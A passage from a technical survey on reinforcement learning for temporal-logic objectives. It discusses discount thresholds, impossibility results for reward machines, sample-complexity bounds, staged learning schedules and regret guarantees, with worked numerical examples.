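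Yang and colleagues also tested the published algorithms on the look-alike pair, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They counted the samples each algorithm needed to come within 0.1 of the optimum with probability 0.9. For the two-discount scheme with Q-learning, this number rose steeply as $p$ fell, and the other algorithms behaved similarly. Yang and colleagues call the growth exponential, presumably because they lowered $p$ by a constant factor each time. The lower bound grows only in proportion to $1/p$.

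### Rewards fixed before the probabilities

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove a related result about translating objectives into rewards before any learning takes place. The designer knows the states, actions, starting state and labels, but not the transition probabilities. Without changing the environment, the designer must choose a discount below one and a reward machine, which is a reward function with finite memory. For the objective "eventually $b$", they prove that there are states, actions and labels such that, for every choice of reward machine and discount, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that maximises the reward does not maximise the probability of reaching $b$.

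In their example, one action leads to the target or to a dead end. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the run may escape to the target at each step. If the first action always reaches the target and escape is impossible, the designer must give the first action a strictly higher value. If escape is instead possible but very rare, and the first action occasionally fails, the discounted values hardly change, so the learner still prefers the first action. But the second action now reaches the target with probability 1, and the first does not.

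With a reward of 1 for arriving at the target, a discount of 0.99, a success probability of 0.9 for the first action and an escape probability of 0.001 per step, the two actions have values of about 0.89 and 0.09. Raising the discount to 0.99999 corrects the preference, but a smaller escape probability would reverse it again. As with the failing loop, this happens because discounted values are continuous in the transition probabilities, while satisfaction probabilities are not. The proof does not assume that the machine has finite memory, so rewards that depend on the whole history also fail.

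The theorem applies when the discount is fixed before the transition probabilities, whereas a threshold can depend on them, so the two are compatible. The theorem also does not cover the sink construction, because that construction adds a state to the environment and does not discount by time. Alur and colleagues therefore define a wider class, sampling-based reductions, in which the designer may modify the environment as long as a program can simulate the new one using the old one as a black box. They show that even in this class, there is no robust reduction from reachability or safety to discounted rewards. A reduction is robust if nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the objective.

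These results rule out a single reward and discount chosen in advance, but a sequence of discounts can still lead to an optimal policy. Later papers sometimes overstate the results. For example, Palasamudram and colleagues write that the results rule out any reduction between the two classes of problems.

For the long-run average reward, Alur and colleagues find that reward machines can express "eventually $b$" and "always $b$". But no machine that reads only the labels works for "infinitely often $b$" in every environment. Such a machine would have to reward constant visits to $b$ more than no visits, so a risky policy with constant visits would earn a higher average reward than a safe one with sufficiently rare visits. They left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could succeed.

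### Bounds that a designer may know

Prior knowledge can replace the missing data, most simply as a positive lower bound $p_{\min}$ on all nonzero transition probabilities. With $p_{\min}=0.001$, the learner has at most a 1% chance of missing a possible transition out of the loop in 4,603 steps. The same bound also gives a usable $\zeta$. In a product with $n$ states, $f_{\max}$ is at most $n/p_{\min}^n$, so the learner loses at most $\tau$ if $1-\zeta\le\tau\,p_{\min}^n/n$.

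This assumption is strong, since a lower bound of 0.001 rules out a breakdown that happens once in a million steps. A simulator's developer may be able to read such a bound from the program, but it is hard to see where one would come from for a physical robot.

A bound $B$ on the transient time is closer to what the sink scheme needs. The transient time is the largest expected number of steps before a run enters a recurrent class, over all positional policies and starting states. A run takes at most one accepting transition per step, so $f_{\max}\le B$, and choosing $\zeta$ with $1-\zeta\le\tau/B$ keeps the loss to at most $\tau$.

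A designer who knows $B$ still does not know how many samples to take. In an example from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, one action satisfies the objective with probability 1/2. The other leads to a region where each attempt to return to the target succeeds with an unknown probability $\beta$. This second action satisfies the objective with probability 1 if $\beta$ is positive, however small, and with probability 0 if $\beta=0$. The transient time is at most 2 in either case and the gap $\delta$ is 1/2, so any $\zeta$ above 0.75 is faithful for every $\beta$. But the learner needs on the order of $1/\beta$ samples to find out which action is better.

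The paper therefore uses a second quantity, the smallest positive probability $p$ of a transition inside a maximal end component, that is, an end component that no larger one contains. With a generative model, its algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac1p+\frac{B}{\tau^2}$$

samples for each pair of a state and an action, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. It first records which transitions occur in the samples, computes the maximal end components of the resulting graph, and then solves the problem of reaching a good one. The two quantities guard against different oversights. A small $p$ means that the learner may miss a rare way back to the target. A large $B$ means that it may miss a rare way out of a region that looks safe. With 100 states, four actions and $p=0.001$, about 15,200 samples per pair are enough to see every internal transition with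 probability 99%.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) assume a bound on a recurrence time $T$, which measures how soon a run shows its long-run behaviour. They report that their algorithm learns from ordinary runs instead of a generative model and needs on the order of $|S|^3|A|\,T^3/\tau^4$ samples. For 100 states, four actions, $T=1{,}000$ and a tolerance of $\tau=0.1$, this expression equals $4\times10^{19}$.

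A time bound of this kind can also be used to choose $\zeta$. Suppose that under every positional policy, a run enters a recurrent class by step $T$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. Failing runs that do so take at most $T$ accepting transitions, and runs that take longer add at most $\eta$ to the loss, so the loss is at most $(1-\zeta)T+\eta$. Unlike $f_{\max}$, this bound is not sensitive to a few extremely long runs.

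The table gives the three bounds for the failing loop when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the maximum allowed loss is 0.01. The learner in fact chooses correctly once $1-\zeta$ is below 0.0099.

| What the designer knows | Value in this example | Sufficient $1-\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest transition probability, and four states | 0.01 | $2.5\times10^{-11}$ |
| Transient time $B$ | 101 steps | $10^{-4}$ |
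| Time $T$ by which 99.5% of runs have settled | 529 steps | $9\times10^{-6}$ |

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) study objectives of reaching a target and assume a bound on the expected conditional distance. As the name suggests, this is the average number of steps to the target on runs that reach it. Let $L$ be this number for an optimal policy, and suppose the learner receives a reward of 1 at the target with an ordinary discount $\gamma$. The value of a policy can never exceed its probability of reaching the target, and by Jensen's inequality the optimal policy is worth at least $\gamma^L a^*$. The policy with the highest value therefore reaches the target with probability at least

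$$\gamma^L a^*\ge a^*-L(1-\gamma).$$

With $L=100$ and $\gamma=0.9999$, the loss is at most 0.01. This bound requires information about one good policy, whereas $f_{\max}$ and $B$ must also cover every bad policy. But the bound applies only once the objective has a target, and if that target is the sink, $L$ grows as the designer raises $\zeta$.

None of these quantities determines the gap $\delta$, so they let a designer limit the loss but not guarantee exact optimality.

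### Raising the discount in stages

A learner without any such knowledge can work in stages. In stage $k$ it fixes a discount $\gamma_k$ and solves the discounted problem to within a small tolerance, with a small probability of failure. This takes a known number of samples, because finite-sample guarantees for discounted rewards hold without knowledge of the transition probabilities. Each later stage uses a discount closer to one and a smaller tolerance. Eventually the discount passes the environment's threshold and the tolerance falls below the gap between the best policies and the rest. If the failure probabilities have a finite sum, then by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

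Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, use this approach to show that a learner can, in the limit, find optimal policies for all omega-regular objectives. They first translate the objective into an average reward using a finite-memory reward machine. This machine must depend on the environment's states and actions, because no machine that reads only the labels works in every environment. They then approximately solve a sequence of discounted problems with discounts tending to one.

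"Optimal in the limit" means that, with probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of the successive policies converge to the best possible value. This doesn't guarantee anything about the policy at any particular time. Suppose a designer sets $1-\zeta=2^{-k}$ in stage $k$, and the loop fails once in $2^{20}$ (about a million) steps. In each of the first 19 stages, the learner chooses the loop, which has satisfaction probability 0, and it switches policy only around stage 20. An observer who saw the same policy 19 times in a row might well conclude that learning had converged. A faster schedule doesn't remove this risk, because the failure rate could be smaller still.

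Each stage is also harder than the one before. Kazemi and colleagues warn that most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as the discount approaches one.

A designer can raise other guesses in the same way. When $B$ is unknown, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* proposes running its algorithm on $N$ samples per pair with the guess $B_N=N^{1/4}$ and the tolerance $N^{-1/4}$, and repeating this as $N$ grows. The result again converges with probability 1. The guess becomes valid when $N$ reaches $B^4$, which is $10^8$ for a transient time of 100 and about $2\times10^{25}$ for the loop that ends after 20 heads in a row.

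### Stages without a discount

Palasamudram and colleagues object that the discounts used by Le and colleagues have no connection to the structure of the MDP, so the analysis gives no insight into when optimal policies appear. They also note that the method has no implementation. Their own algorithm, presented at ICML 2026, learns to reach a target without converting the objective into discounted rewards.

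In stage $k$, it guesses that no positive transition probability is below $p_k=2^{-k}$, and sets both the tolerance $\varepsilon_k$ and the permitted failure probability $\delta_k$ to $2^{-k}$ as well. It then simulates a number of episodes, in which it mostly follows the best actions found so far and sometimes acts at random. An episode ends at the target or when the run appears to be stuck in an end component. To accept an apparent end component as real with error probability $\delta_C$, the algorithm requires at least

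$$\frac{\ln\delta_C}{\ln(1-p_k)}$$

samples of every action that seems to stay inside. It collapses each end component into a single state, so that endless waiting cannot keep a false value alive. From cautious estimates of the transition probabilities, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state, and it outputs a positional policy that is optimal in the estimated model.

Once $p_k$ is at most the true $p_{\min}$, running enough episodes in stage $k$ gives a policy within $2^{-k}$ of optimal with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$. Once $2^{-k}$ is also smaller than the gap in value between the optimal and the best suboptimal positional policies, that policy is exactly optimal. (The paper allows equality here, in which case a suboptimal policy could still be within $2^{-k}$ of optimal, but waiting one more stage fixes this.) The failure probabilities have a finite sum,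 so with probability 1 only finitely many stages return a suboptimal policy.

Palasamudram and colleagues write $K_{\text{opt}}$ for the stage at which the first two conditions hold. They claim that only optimal policies appear beyond it, and that someone who knew the MDP's parameters could predict this stage exactly. The proof shows slightly less, because each later stage $k$ can still fail with probability up to $2^{-k}$, which makes the last bad stage random. If $K_{\text{opt}}=7$, the chance of any failure from then on is at most 1.6%. They also state that $K_{\text{opt}}$ depends only on the gap, but by their definition it also depends on $p_{\min}$.

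If the transition probabilities are rational, the gap is at least $(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\,2^{-2|S|}$, where $D$ is the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one action. In the four-state example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the true gap of 1/2 and the smallest probability of 0.01 give $K_{\text{opt}}=7$. Using the general bound instead of the true gap would put $K_{\text{opt}}$ at stage 131.

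Their guarantee is formally stronger than convergence in value, since it means that the policies are exactly optimal from some stage onwards. But the two guarantees coincide if a learner outputs only positional policies on a finite product, because there are then finitely many satisfaction probabilities, and a sequence of them can converge to the best one only by eventually equalling it.

The objection to discounts also has limited force. Someone who knew properties of the MDP such as $f_{\max}$ and $\delta$ could also compute the stage at which a discount passes its threshold. For the loop that fails once in $2^{20}$ steps, the guess $p_k$ becomes valid at stage 20, which is about when the schedule $1-\zeta=2^{-k}$ starts to give the right answer. Before that, the test for end components makes the same mistake as the discount schedule. At stage 15, with $\delta_C=0.01$ and the minimum number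 of samples, it would accept the faulty loop as permanent with probability 0.87.

In experiments on nine standard benchmarks, the learned policy settled at a median of stage 2 and a mean of stage 2.3. Palasamudram and colleagues present this as support for their theory. At stage 2, however, the guess $p_k$ is 1/4, so the guarantee does not yet apply to any model with a smaller transition probability. The early success suggests that the benchmarks contain no rare but decisive transitions. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the bounds on the value started to tighten only around stage 16, so a user who waited for this before trusting the policy would have waited much longer than necessary.

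### Promises about the average policy

A regret guarantee limits the total loss during learning, not the quality of the final policy. Regret is the sum, over all steps, of the shortfall between the satisfaction probability of the learner's current policy and the best possible. An algorithm is regret-free if the average shortfall per step tends to zero. Majumdar and colleagues proposed such an algorithm for LTL objectives in 2025. Palasamudram and colleagues consider its guarantee much weaker than their own because it permits infinitely many suboptimal policies. For example, a learner that used a bad policy only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would use it 1,000 times in the first million steps and never stop, but its average shortfall would still tend to zero.

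Unlike convergence in the limit, an explicit regret bound limits the loss after a finite number of steps. Such a bound cannot depend on the size of the model alone. If it did, a learner could stop after enough steps and pick one of its past policies at random, and this policy would probably be close to optimal. Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of finite-sample guarantee is impossible, so the regret bound must also depend on some unknown property of the environment, such as its smallest transition probability.
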